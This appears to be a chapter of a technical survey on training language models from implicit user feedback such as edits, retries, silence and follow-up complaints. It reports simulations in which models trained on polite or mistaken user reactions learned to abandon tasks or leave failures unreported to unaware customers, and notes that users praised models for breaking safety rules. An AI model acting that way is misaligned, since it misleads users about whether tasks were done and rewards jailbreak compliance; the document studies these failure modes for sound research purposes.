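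Ten people used the system over two days to invite simulated speakers. One reported that changes to greetings, closings and phrasing carried over, so later drafts needed fewer edits. Average self-rated effort fell from 3.2 to 1.9 on a seven-point scale, though with ten people this could be due to chance (p = 0.054). Participants did not become noticeably more willing to let the assistant send clarification emails without their approval. One participant explained that such emails usually fall outside any plan or policy. Edits seem to be better evidence about style, which recurs, than about what a new situation requires.

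An edit that adds no new information may correct a mistake or just replace one acceptable wording with another. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, measured how often each happens. Language-technology researchers, most of them French speakers, edited French machine translations of scientific abstracts, often from their own papers. A second group, made up of translators and linguists, also edited translations, and annotators examined the 24 that both groups had edited.

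| What the editor did | Researchers | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected an error | 255 | 194 |
| Replaced correct text with other correct text | 99 | 49 |
| Changed an error without correcting it | 30 | 33 |
| Replaced correct text with an error | 33 | 26 |
| Left an error unchanged | 68 | 131 |

Of the 719 changes, 62% corrected an error, 21% replaced text that was already correct, and 17% either failed to fix an error or introduced one. Overall quality still rose from 62 out of 100 to 87 for the researchers and 78 for the translators, so a pair that ranks the whole edited text above the draft would usually be right. But training on that pair rewards every change, including the 38% that didn't correct an error.

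The last row of the table matters most for supervised training. The researchers overlooked 19% of the errors and the translators 37%, so a model that imitates the edited texts also learns those errors. The translators may have lacked the specialist knowledge to notice them, or may have followed their profession's rule of changing only what is necessary. *Beyond Human-Only* (2024) found that editors change human translations less than machine ones, and suggests that they may overlook errors in text that reads like a person's. If so, edits could become less informative as models write more naturally.

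People also disagree about when to edit. For *skLEP* (2025), a set of language tests in Slovak, other annotators reviewed 30 machine translations that a native speaker had chosen to correct. They thought 16 had needed no correction. Most of the edits they assessed improved the text, but one made it worse by repeating a word.

Professional editing is more dependable. Chakrabarty and colleagues hired 18 writers, who made 8,035 edits to 1,057 paragraphs from language models' fiction and essays. Other experts generally preferred the writers' versions to versions edited by a language model, and preferred both to the originals. The writers also labeled each edit with a category, such as cliché or unnecessary exposition, which ordinary users don't do. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) trained reward models on preferences implied by edits, and the models reached 74% accuracy on a benchmark of writing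 quality.

### Minimal repairs and the limits of edit distance

Someone who edits a draft usually keeps its structure, even if they would have organised the text differently. The tenant might have put the repair request first if they had written the email from scratch, but moving it wasn't worth the trouble. Their edit therefore isn't evidence that they liked the order of draft B.

Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) show in *StalePO* how strongly a draft shapes the edited text. They work on translation at Amazon, where they had human corrections of an older system's output available to train a newer, better model. In 24,220 English-to-Hindi segments, the corrected text was closer to the old system's draft 55% of the time and to the new model's translation 24% of the time, with the rest tied.

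The corrections were worse than the new model's own output in most respects, but better in a few, such as following the company's style guide. The model gained little from these strengths through either supervised training or DPO. The share of Hindi segments that passed all seven quality checks rose by 1.8 percentage points with supervised training and fell by 0.4 points with DPO, which is within the margin of error.

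Dhaipule and colleagues' own method lowers the probability of both the correction and the old draft, but lowers the draft's further, so the model learns from the difference without copying either text. A second term in the loss keeps the model's own original translation from becoming less likely, and a third limits how far the model's predictions can shift at each token. Together, the three terms raised the pass rate by 14.9 points as judged by a language model and by 13.8 as judged by professional translators. The method suits corrections of an outdated model's work, but Dhaipule and colleagues recommend imitating the edited text when it is better than the new model's in every way.

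The same experiment shows that edit distance can mislead. The supervised model's translations were closest to the human corrections, while those from the much better method were among the furthest away. The style guide called for everyday borrowings, such as a Hindi spelling of "enter", but the corrections often kept the formal Hindi word. A developer who judged the models by their distance from old edits would have chosen the supervised model.

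Edit distance is also a crude measure of how much a mistake matters or how long it takes to fix. If draft B had said "flat 5", correcting the number would have given an edit distance of only 1, although leaving it could have sent the repairer to the wrong door. Changing a greeting and a sign-off might give a distance of 6. *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance* (2024) proposes a measure based on how much compression software can shrink the edited text by reusing parts of the draft. This measure handles changes to whole passages better than traditional ones, and it tracked editing time more closely. But even an accurate measure of effort doesn't measure quality. In *DivEMT* (2022), a study of professional translators working into six languages, the amount of editing varied widely between languages and translation systems and had little relation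 to automatic quality scores.

### Edits outside the log

If the tenant had fixed draft B in a mail program, a rule that treats copying as approval would have labeled B as good, even though the tenant rewrote half of it. A log may also contain only part of an edit. If someone corrects the date in the chat product but rewrites the opening in a mail program, the opening will look acceptable in the log.

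These gaps aren't random. People probably tend to make their final changes in the program where they send or publish the text, so the missing edits may include many that depend on the reader or the occasion. A writing assistant built into a mail program can compare its draft with the message the user sends, and a code editor can check how much of a suggestion remains later, but a separate chat window can do neither.

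## Does an answer left alone count as approved?

Users don't retry or edit most answers, and training pipelines often count those answers as good. Irvine and colleagues, for example, gave a label of 1 to every response that users didn't regenerate. At Chai's retry rate of around 20%, about four in five labels would come from users doing nothing.

Suppose the tenant had received draft B and neither retried nor edited it. A log that covers only those two actions would look the same in all of these cases:

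| Reason for doing nothing | What happened | Is the label "good" right? |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | The tenant sent the email unchanged | Yes |
| Unnoticed error | The draft gave the wrong flat number and the tenant didn't spot it | No |
| Giving up | The tenant disliked the draft and phoned Ms Okafor | No |
| Repair elsewhere | The tenant rewrote half of the draft in a mail program | Only for the half they kept |
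| No time | The tenant had to leave before reading the draft | Unknown |

Users often do nothing about a bad answer. In Kim and colleagues' study, participants did nothing about 34.4% of the ChatGPT answers that disappointed them.

### How much silence reveals

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for failures in 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection covering 2023 and 2024. They found failures in 63% of the conversations, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem. In the most common pattern, the "walkaway", the user leaves with the problem unsolved. In another, the "confidence trap", the model confidently gives a wrong answer and the user accepts it.

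These figures let us calculate how often a silent conversation is a failed one. Let $f$ be the share of conversations that fail and $s$ the share of failures that draw no complaint. If users never complain about a success, then

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{f s}{f s + (1 - f)}$$

With $f = 0.63$ and $s = 0.79$, learning that the user didn't complain lowers the probability of failure by only six percentage points, to 57%.

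When Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer 2,000 of the prompts again, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. If 10% of conversations fail and 79% of failures are still silent, labeling every silent conversation as good would be right 92% of the time, compared with 90% for labeling every conversation as good, whatever the user did.

Potts and Sudhof also report that most of the newer models' failures are still invisible. This was almost inevitable because they used only conversations with a single user message, so users had no chance to complain about the answer. Models assigned the failure labels, and a user may have been happy with an answer that a strict reader would call a failure.

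Silence is stronger evidence of success when it comes from a skilled user. For *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), Potts and Sudhof had a model grade how skilfully people used ChatGPT in about 21,000 WildChat conversations. The most skilled users had a failure in 64% of their conversations, partly because they attempted harder tasks, but only 22% of those failures were invisible. The least skilled had a failure in 24% of theirs, and 86% of those were invisible. By the same calculation, knowing that a user stayed silent lowers the estimated probability of failure from 64% to 28% for the most skilled users, but only from 24% to 21% for the least skilled.

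Part of this difference arises because the model that graded skill counted refining an answer as a sign of skill and passive acceptance as a sign of its absence. But a developer can use the pattern without measuring skill. Silence from a user who often corrects a model's answers is better evidence of approval than silence from a user who never does.

### The ten-second rule

Code editors often treat inaction as rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* (2025) gives an open-source recipe for training a code-completion model on programmers' reactions. The editor suggests code at the cursor, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. If they make some other edit or don't press Tab within ten seconds, the software records a rejection.

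It makes sense to treat code suggestions and chat answers differently. A suggestion that the programmer ignores never enters the program, but a user can read a chat answer and act on it without pressing anything.

The ten-second limit is arbitrary, though, and RLinf's developers don't explain it. A programmer who takes eleven seconds to read a suggestion and accept it counts as rejecting it. Longer suggestions take longer to read, so the model could earn more reward by keeping its suggestions short. Programmers who type the suggested line themselves also count as rejecting it. Counting the characters that programmers keep, as GitHub does for Copilot, depends less on reading speed.

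The published results don't test the rule that an answer left alone counts as approved. RLinf's developers didn't have enough users, so they had another language model score the completions from 0 to 10 instead of inferring approval from programmers leaving them alone. Training raised the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 4.5 to 6.9.

### Errors that clinicians leave in drafts

Some hospitals use language models to draft replies to patients' messages, and clinicians review the drafts. Clinicians know the subject and are responsible for what they send, so they should review more carefully than most chat users do.

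In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) asked nine eye surgeons in India to answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one surgeon wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft by GPT-4o, and a third told the model how to change the draft. The surgeons who could edit directly changed only 34 of the 144 drafts.

They didn't agree with everything they left alone. One surgeon would have advised waiting two weeks before washing one's hair, but he kept the draft's advice to wait one week because the draft was "not completely wrong". A training pipeline would record the unchanged advice as approved.

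Haste probably doesn't explain this. The surgeons spent an average of 28 seconds per draft overall and 50 seconds on those they edited, which implies about 21 seconds on each draft they left unchanged, long enough to read a few sentences.

The effort of making a change may matter more. Surgeons who could tell the model what to fix changed 51 of the 144 drafts. Some found it hard to fit a new sentence into a draft, and those using phones found direct editing particularly awkward. If that effort discourages edits, a clumsier editing tool would produce more "approved" answers from the same model.

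Most of the unedited drafts were probably good. Other surgeons, who didn't know how each answer had been produced, rated the answers based on drafts as more accurate, more complete and less harmful than those written from scratch. Labelling an unedited draft "good" would therefore usually be right, but we couldn't tell from the label whether the surgeon agreed with the advice or merely tolerated it.

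A larger study of real messages, *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), used a language model to look for errors in 1,570 drafts at Stanford's hospitals and clinics. It found an average of 0.27 errors per draft in the 132 that clinicians used and 0.69 in the 1,438 they discarded. Choosing to use a draft is therefore evidence of its quality.

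The errors in the used drafts were also somewhat more likely to be subtle ones, such as leaving out advice to seek urgent care or instructions for worsening symptoms. This fits the idea that clinicians notice a wrong name more easily than missing advice, but the evidence is thin. The used drafts contained only 36 errors, so one or two errors could account for each of these differences. The model that labeled the errors matched a physician's labels exactly on only 50 of 100 messages. The study also counted errors in the drafts, not in the sent messages, so clinicians may have fixed some of them.

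An unused draft isn't necessarily a bad one. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of drafts overall. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. Counting all unused drafts as rejected would penalize the model for writing replies that nobody needed.

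Choosing a draft isn't necessarily approval either. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians writing in Dutch sent 919 replies. For 42% of them, they left the draft untouched and started from a blank page. When they started from the draft, they kept more than a tenth of its text only 43% of the time.

Clinicians also seem to edit more in practice than the surgeons did in Sharma and colleagues' study. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that few clinicians used the drafts in live trials, and almost all drafts needed editing before sending. General questions about cataract surgery may be easier for a model to answer than messages about a particular patient's treatment.

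### Training on polite thanks

None of these studies trained a model on what the clinicians left alone. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) simulated what happens when a model learns every night from reactions to its work, some of which are misleading. In each run, a small language model of 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters attempted 30 tasks a day, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge then chose the attempts that seemed good, and the model trained on them overnight. Most of the 127 runs lasted two weeks, and the longest lasted a year.

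Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model has to find and buy what a user asks for. Kongsilp scored the model from 0 to 100 on shopping requests it hadn't trained on. The score started at about 13. When the judge knew the true outcome of each purchase, the score reached 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, its score averaged 55 after a week but fell to 27 after two.

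Kongsilp then built a separate model to classify the user's reactions as approval, disapproval or unclear. Its input included the request and what the user did or wrote next, but not the attempt itself. Unclear reactions had no effect on the shopping model's training. The classifier labeled silence as unclear, unlike a pipeline that counts every untouched answer as good.

| Reader | How it learned to read reactions | Simulated shopper | Scores of the five runs on day 14 |
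|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | satisfaction labels from real chats, with silence added as unclear | states the outcome plainly or stays silent | four at 34–59, one at 6 |
| Version 2 | labels from a larger model, including sarcastic and politely unhappy reactions | may be polite, vague or move on without comment | two at 55 and 57, three at 0–3 |
| Version 3 | as version 2, but it first asks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result | same as for version 2 | four at 53–60, one at 0 |

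The three runs that collapsed with version 2 took only one night of training to do so. Each had learned from one to three attempts in which the model bought nothing and the shopper thanked it politely and left. One shopper wanted size 6.5 loafers for under $60. The model didn't buy any, and the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and said they would leave it for now. Version 2 gave this reaction the top score, with 92% confidence.

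Training on such attempts taught the model to stop buying. Before training, it bought something in 19% of the test tasks. In the runs that collapsed, that fell to 4%. By then nearly every new attempt was a failure, so any further mistakes by the reader reinforced the habit of not buying.

Version 3 misclassified only 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as successes, compared with 15.8% for version 2. But it missed more real approval, and the model learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 or 21 when the judge knew the true outcome. The four runs that had done well fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at most 10% of their training examples were failures. Kongsilp leaves the cause open. A shortage of examples isn't an obvious explanation, because runs with version 1 learned from even fewer and still held their gains for two weeks.

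Across 97 two-week runs, the share of failed attempts among the training examples had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the final score. Kongsilp points out that this is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed can supply only failures. The correlation also weakens to −0.61 without the runs in which the judge knew the true outcome.

The first night gives better evidence, because all the models started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs that used a reader, seven trained on a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended at 3 or below. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and it had never trained on anything.

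Since the users were simulated, the results depend on how Kongsilp wrote them. Kongsilp set the more realistic shopper to give up half the time when the model bought nothing, so the number of misleading thank-yous was partly a design choice. The shopper also had the same 20% chance of staying silent after every outcome, so silence carried no information in these runs. They therefore can't show how informative silence is among real users. Version 3's instructions included an example almost identical to the give-ups that had misled version 2, so its success isn't an independent test.

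A few bad examples may also do less harm to larger models. In WebShop, these small models learned little more than how to complete a purchase, which may be easier to unlearn than a subtler skill.

### What users want and what they can check

WebShop's simulated users knew whether they had received the right product. To see what happens when users don't know, Kongsilp used τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which the model changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer can't see. Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the customer, and version 3 of the reader chose the training examples.

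In 80% of the conversations that the reader accepted, the model had failed but the customer had thanked it. One customer asked the model to cancel all their upcoming flights. The model didn't cancel them, but the customer thanked it and said that was all they needed. The reader gave this reaction the top score with 99% confidence. It correctly judged that the customer was satisfied, but the customer was satisfied because they believed the flights were cancelled.

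The larger of the two models then got worse, completing 4% of the test tasks after 30 days, down from 23%. Training on true outcomes also reduced its success rate, to 13%. With only three runs of each kind, the gap between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The difference was clearer on airline tasks, where the success rate was 35% after training on true outcomes and 2% after training on customers' reactions.

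Interpreting the customers' reactions more skillfully couldn't have fixed this. They wanted their flights cancelled and their thanks were sincere, but they had no way to check the result. A user's reaction depends on how good the answer seems to them, so it is reliable evidence only about what they can judge.

The same applies when a user says nothing. Suppose draft B had told Ms Okafor that the law gave her 24 hours to restore the heating. The tenant could judge whether the email was too stiff or too long, but might not know whether that deadline was real. Leaving the sentence in would be some evidence that the tenant liked its tone, but no evidence that it was true. A developer who counted the whole email as approved would reward the model for making confident legal claims, whether or not they were correct.

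Even experts who can check an answer may not do so. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms. They had each image in front of them, along with a suggestion that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

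Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that people also defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Experience seems to help people catch invented facts. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, a draft mentioned a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Five of the six physicians removed them, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. This was the only invention in 50 drafts, so this evidence is anecdotal.

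Omissions are harder to catch because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, makes this point but also reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Close review can therefore remove most of a text's errors, but a chat log doesn't show whether the user read the answer closely or only glanced at it.

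Kongsilp suggests also learning from later events, such as a returned purchase or a cancelled booking, since these can expose failures that the user couldn't see at the time. A shop or an airline might have such records, but a chat company usually won't know what happened after the conversation.

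## How noisy are follow-up messages as labels?

Instead of regenerating draft A, the tenant could have replied "Much too formal, and please keep it to a few lines." A developer reading that wouldn't have to guess what was wrong. Disappointed users in Kim and colleagues' study explained what they wanted about four times as often as they did anything like a retry. But before a follow-up message can serve as a label, a person or a model has to classify it as criticism of the answer or just a continuation of the task.

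### Query chains

People also follow up with search engines by rewording their searches. On Cornell's library website, Radlinski and Joachims saw people search for "Lexis Nexus" and then try again with the database's correct name, "Lexis Nexis". They called a series of searches for the same thing a query chain. If the user clicks a result of the second search, that page was presumably a better answer to the first search than the results the user saw there, so a developer can pair the page with those results. These pairs can train the engine to return a page that the first search missed, while clicks within one list can only reorder what the engine found.

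The pairs were most reliable when the user had clicked nothing in the first list. Human judges agreed with 84.5% of those pairs, close to the 86.4% agreement between judges. When the user had clicked something before searching again, the judges agreed with only 67.7% of the pairs from the same rule. A similar rule, which compares the clicked page with links skipped in an earlier search, did no better than guessing on reversed pages in the 2007 extension of the eye-tracking study. So a reworded search is strong evidence against the first results mainly when the user clicked none of them. In chat, a reworded prompt might deserve more weight if the user copied nothing from the first answer.

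Radlinski and Joachims also had to work out which searches belonged together. They assumed that two searches from the same internet address within half an hour were part of one chain, which was right 91.6% of the time. A trained classifier reached 96.5%, but they decided the improvement wasn't worth the extra computation.

The chains were useful despite these errors. In a live test against a ranking trained only on single searches, a ranking trained with the chains attracted more clicks in 17% of searches and fewer in 13%. The other 70% were ties.

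### How often users comment on an answer

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for feedback in two public collections of chats: WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which comes from a website where people try out and compare models. They read 109 conversations and decided whether each message after the first was feedback on the previous answer. They counted praise and four kinds of negative feedback: rewording the request, pointing out a mistake, explaining how to correct it, and asking for something the answer had left out.

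By this definition, 165 of 179 follow-up messages in WildChat were feedback, and very few were positive. In LMSYS, 106 of 148 were feedback, but an earlier study had selected those conversations because they contained feedback.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, got a very different result using conversations from WildChat. They had GPT-4o check almost 149,000 multi-turn conversations for signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, or dissatisfaction, such as a request for a revision. It found such signs in only about 12.8% of them.

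GPT-4o missed some feedback, and Liu and colleagues' 34 WildChat conversations included some very long ones, but the definition of feedback probably matters too. Liu and colleagues count "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as feedback because it implies that the first plot fell short. But a user who was happy with the plot could also ask for this as a next step. Follow-up feedback can look rare or almost universal depending on whether a developer counts such requests.

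### Vague prompts and praise for bad behaviour

Users may also be dissatisfied because their own prompt was unclear. Liu and colleagues scored prompts from 0 to 1 by averaging seven qualities, including specificity and complexity. In LMSYS, prompts that led to negative feedback scored 0.23, and randomly chosen prompts scored 0.31. In WildChat, the scores were almost identical (0.32 and 0.31). The link between poor prompts and complaints may therefore be limited to sites like LMSYS, where people go to test models. Refusals explain little of the negative feedback, since they made up less than 3% of answers in every group.

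Praise was a risky label. The LMSYS prompts that led to praise had the lowest quality, at 0.18. Many came from users who tried to get the model to break its safety rules and praised it when it did. A developer who trains a model to repeat praised answers would reward it for complying with these requests.

### Training on what users complained about

Liu and colleagues then tested whether negative feedback could improve a model. They took 20,000 conversations in which the user had criticised an answer, and used a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to write a new answer to each original prompt. In one version they gave it only the prompt, and in another they added the old answer and the user's criticism. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate the new answers. For comparison, they also trained on new answers to randomly chosen prompts, and used KTO to train directly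 on "good" and "bad" labels from the follow-ups.

The table shows the results with WildChat data. MT-Bench has 80 short questions, and WildBench has longer, more detailed requests from real users. A language model grades the answers on both, and higher scores are better.

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
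| Good and bad labels (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to criticised prompts | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the criticism in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the criticism gave the best scores on short questions but the worst of the three sets of new answers on long ones. With LMSYS data, it again lowered scores on WildBench, and on MT-Bench it raised only Vicuna's. Random prompts worked nearly as well or better for Mistral, so most of its improvement came from imitating a stronger model.

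Liu and colleagues suggest that users already state clearly what they want in WildBench requests, so a model trained to guess at unstated wishes follows those requests less closely. As with the tenant's edit, the new answer may also contain details that weren't in the original prompt.

### Training on dissatisfaction alone

Shi and colleagues built a dataset of 20,281 preference pairs from WildChat messages in which users expressed dissatisfaction, and later researchers have reused it. The rejected text in each pair is the answer the user complained about. GPT-4o summarises what the user seems to want and writes the preferred text to match, so only the rejected text comes from the original conversation.

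Training on these pairs raised the small model Phi 3 from 24.3% to 34.9% on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model compares answers with those of a reference model. Most of this gain was available without user feedback, since training instead on pairs that GPT-4o had both written and judged raised Phi 3 to 32.5%.

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) does not need a stronger model. It is based on the observation that users complain more often than they praise. In the version of the WildFeedback data used in the paper, 12% of conversations contained dissatisfaction and 5% contained satisfaction.

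DRIFT uses the answer that drew the complaint as the rejected half of a pair. For the preferred half, the model in training writes a new answer, given the complaint and an instruction to improve. DPO then trains the model on these pairs, and the improved model writes new preferred answers for the next round. The rejected answers stay the same, which is meant to keep the two halves from becoming too similar for the model to learn much from them.

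Before the first round, Wang and colleagues trained the model on 491 conversations in which a dissatisfied user became satisfied after a revision. The table shows results for two sizes of Qwen2.5 when the researchers used all the dissatisfied conversations. The last two columns adjust for the judge's tendency to prefer longer answers.

| Stage | WildBench, 7B | WildBench, 14B | AlpacaEval 2 wins, 7B | AlpacaEval 2 wins, 14B | Adjusted wins, 7B | Adjusted wins, 14B |
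|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.7 | 55.1 | 37.7% | 36.7% | 39.7% | 43.6% |
| After the 491 pairs | 49.1 | 54.9 | 42.7% | 40.3% | 42.1% | 45.8% |
| DRIFT, first round | 50.6 | 57.3 | 43.9% | 48.6% | 40.3% | 47.5% |
| DRIFT, second round | 51.7 | 58.3 | 46.6% | 45.3% | 42.7% | 44.9% |

WildBench scores rose by about three points, nearly all from DRIFT itself. The AlpacaEval gains are large only without adjusting for length. With the adjustment, most of the smaller model's gain comes from the 491 pairs, and the larger model scored slightly lower after the second round than before the first.

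It is also unclear how much the complaints contributed. The rejected answers came from older ChatGPT models and the preferred ones from Qwen, so training rewards whatever is typical of Qwen, whether or not users care about it. Retries handled by a second model have the same flaw. Wang and colleagues also ran DRIFT on a dataset of answers rated by GPT-4, with no users involved. WildBench scores rose by up to 2.3 points for the smaller model and 4.2 for the larger one, about as much as with real complaints. Using randomly chosen ChatGPT answers as the rejected texts would help show what the complaints add.

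DRIFT beat a method that uses answers that satisfied users as the preferred texts. That method lowered WildBench scores. But the praised answers came from older models and may have been worse than what Qwen could already write, so the result doesn't establish that complaints are better evidence than praise.

### Averaging one user's requests

Many complaints are about personal taste. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. They used a language model to classify real complaints, and it classified only 47.9% as corrections that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. Training a general model on the rest would teach it to apply individual users' preferences to everyone.

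*UPSHIFT* uses personal feedback only for the person who gave it. The method doesn't train the model. It records the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, while the model writes its first answer in a session and again while it writes the answer after the user's follow-ups. Subtracting one from the other gives a direction of change, and averaging over a user's $S$ sessions gives

$$v_u = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\big(h_{s,\text{after}} - h_{s,\text{first}}\big)$$

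When the user asks something new, the software adds a small multiple of $v_u$ to the model's activations as it writes. If someone keeps asking for shorter answers on different subjects, averaging across sessions should mostly cancel the changes of subject and preserve the shift towards brevity. Misreadings should also cancel if they are unrelated to each other. Averaging 60 sessions would reduce their typical effect to $1/\sqrt{60}$, or about 13%, of the effect in one session, but it would not reduce a mistake that the model makes every time.

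The evaluation used 40 simulated users, each played by a language model given a real person's LinkedIn profile. Each user had 60 conversations. Another language model, given the same profile, then compared answers on new topics with and without the adjustment. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the best version raised the Elo rating (the system used to rank chess players) from 1364 to 1605, a gap that corresponds to winning about 80% of comparisons.

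Much of the improvement may have little to do with the individual user. Steering the same model with directions taken from other users gave ratings only 32 to 72 points lower than steering with the user's own, which corresponds to the user's own directions winning 55% to 60% of comparisons. This is a rough estimate because the check covered only five users and the ratings come from separate sets of comparisons. The LinkedIn profiles also didn't describe how anyone likes their answers, so the simulated users' preferences were a language model's guesses. Real users may be less consistent, in which case averaging would reveal a weaker pattern.

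### What a written reason adds to a retry

Liu and colleagues' results might suggest that the content of a complaint has little value. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this more directly. They took good answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming and mathematics, and had a language model introduce errors, for example by deleting an essential step or reversing a condition. A second model then tried to improve each faulty answer, with varying amounts of help. The table shows how often it fixed the error.

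| What the feedback told the model | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

For both models, knowing only that something was wrong gave about a third of the benefit of a full correction. A developer can learn at most that much from a retry, and not even that if the user retried out of curiosity. The written reason helped the weaker model more, since it found fewer errors without help. However, these corrections were always right, unlike some that real users make.

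For complaints from real chats, the feedback raised the share of answers that addressed the complaint from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such gains because they used models as judges. When only the answer written with feedback addressed the complaint, a stronger Gemini model preferred that answer 34% of the time if Gemini 3 Flash had written both answers, and 54% if Qwen had. The judge seemed to favour changes in style over corrections it couldn't have made itself.

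This is a plausible objection to Liu and colleagues' results, since they also relied on automatic judges, but the figures from real chats are not very reliable. A model decided which answers had addressed the complaint, and its decisions agreed only weakly with a person's (Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa was 0.81 for the inserted errors, but the judge still chose the corrected Gemini answer only 54.6% of the time in that test. The experiments also involved no training, so they don't show that training on complaints would improve a model.

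### Errors in reading the messages

A retry is easy to log correctly, but software that uses follow-up messages first has to find the complaints among them. In the table, precision is the share of messages the classifier flagged that human annotators labelled the same way, and recall is the share of the annotators' examples that the classifier found.

| Study | Classifier | Looking for | Precision | Recall |
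|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | any feedback | 61% | 36% |
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-4o | satisfaction | 73% | 74% |
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-4o | dissatisfaction | 83% | 48% |

GPT-4o-mini did badly at identifying feedback. Annotators counted 83% of the follow-ups in Liu and colleagues' sample as feedback, so labelling every follow-up as feedback would have been more precise. GPT-4o did better but missed half of the dissatisfied messages. Newer models are probably more accurate, but even people don't fully agree on what counts as dissatisfaction. Shi and colleagues' annotators had a kappa of 0.54 with each other and 0.50 with GPT-4o.

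Precision may also be lower in a full log than in a test. Shi and colleagues' figures imply that about 30% of the messages in their test were dissatisfied, and that GPT-4o wrongly flagged about 4% of the others. In the full collection, it flagged only 4.4% of messages. If its false alarm rate was the same there, a large share of those flags would be wrong. We can't assume that the test's 83% precision holds for the whole dataset, although ordinary messages may be easier to classify than those in the test.

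Detecting a complaint where there is none does more damage than missing a real one. A missed complaint usually means one lost example, unless the pipeline counts every answer without a complaint as good. A false alarm labels an answer the user liked as the rejected one in a preference pair. The opposite mistake, reading a polite reaction to a failure as approval, ruined some of Kongsilp's shopping models.

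Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without a separate classifier. Their method measures how the model's view of its own answer changes once it has read the user's next message. For each word or word fragment in the answer, let $p$ be the probability that the model gives it based on the conversation and the answer up to that point, and let $q$ be the probability once the model has also read the follow-up. The method calculates

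$$A = \log \frac{q}{p}$$

Training makes the word more likely if $A$ is positive and less likely if $A$ is negative. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet" and complains. The complaint makes the words after "YES" less likely, so training discourages those words without rejecting the whole answer. If the next message is unrelated to the answer, the probabilities should barely change and the model should learn little from it.

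Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved on every benchmark, rising from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2. The 4-billion-parameter version rose from 37.9% to 46.1% on the same test but got slightly worse at difficult mathematics and programming questions. The method depends on the model understanding the follow-up. If a user thanks the model for an answer that failed, the model may become more confident in that answer.

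## Can bias and noise be corrected before training?

Noise is random error. If users pick the worse of two answers by accident a third of the time, the better answer still wins two thirds of the comparisons, and a developer with enough comparisons can tell which answer is better. Bias is error in a consistent direction. If people copy long answers because they look thorough, a million copies will favour length as much as a thousand do, so collecting more data makes the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the truth.

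To correct for bias, developers need to know how likely each judgment was to be logged, and to correct for noise, they need to know how often the labels are wrong.

### Weighting clicks by the chance of being seen

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, derived a correction for position bias from a simple model of clicking. A user clicks a result if they look at it and find it relevant, and the chance that they look depends only on its rank. This chance is the propensity, the probability that the developer observes the user's judgment at all. If the engine shows result $y$ at rank $k(y)$, then

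$$P(\text{click on } y) = p_{k(y)}\, r(y)$$

where $p_k$ is the propensity at rank $k$, and $r(y)$ is 1 if the result is relevant to this user and 0 if not.

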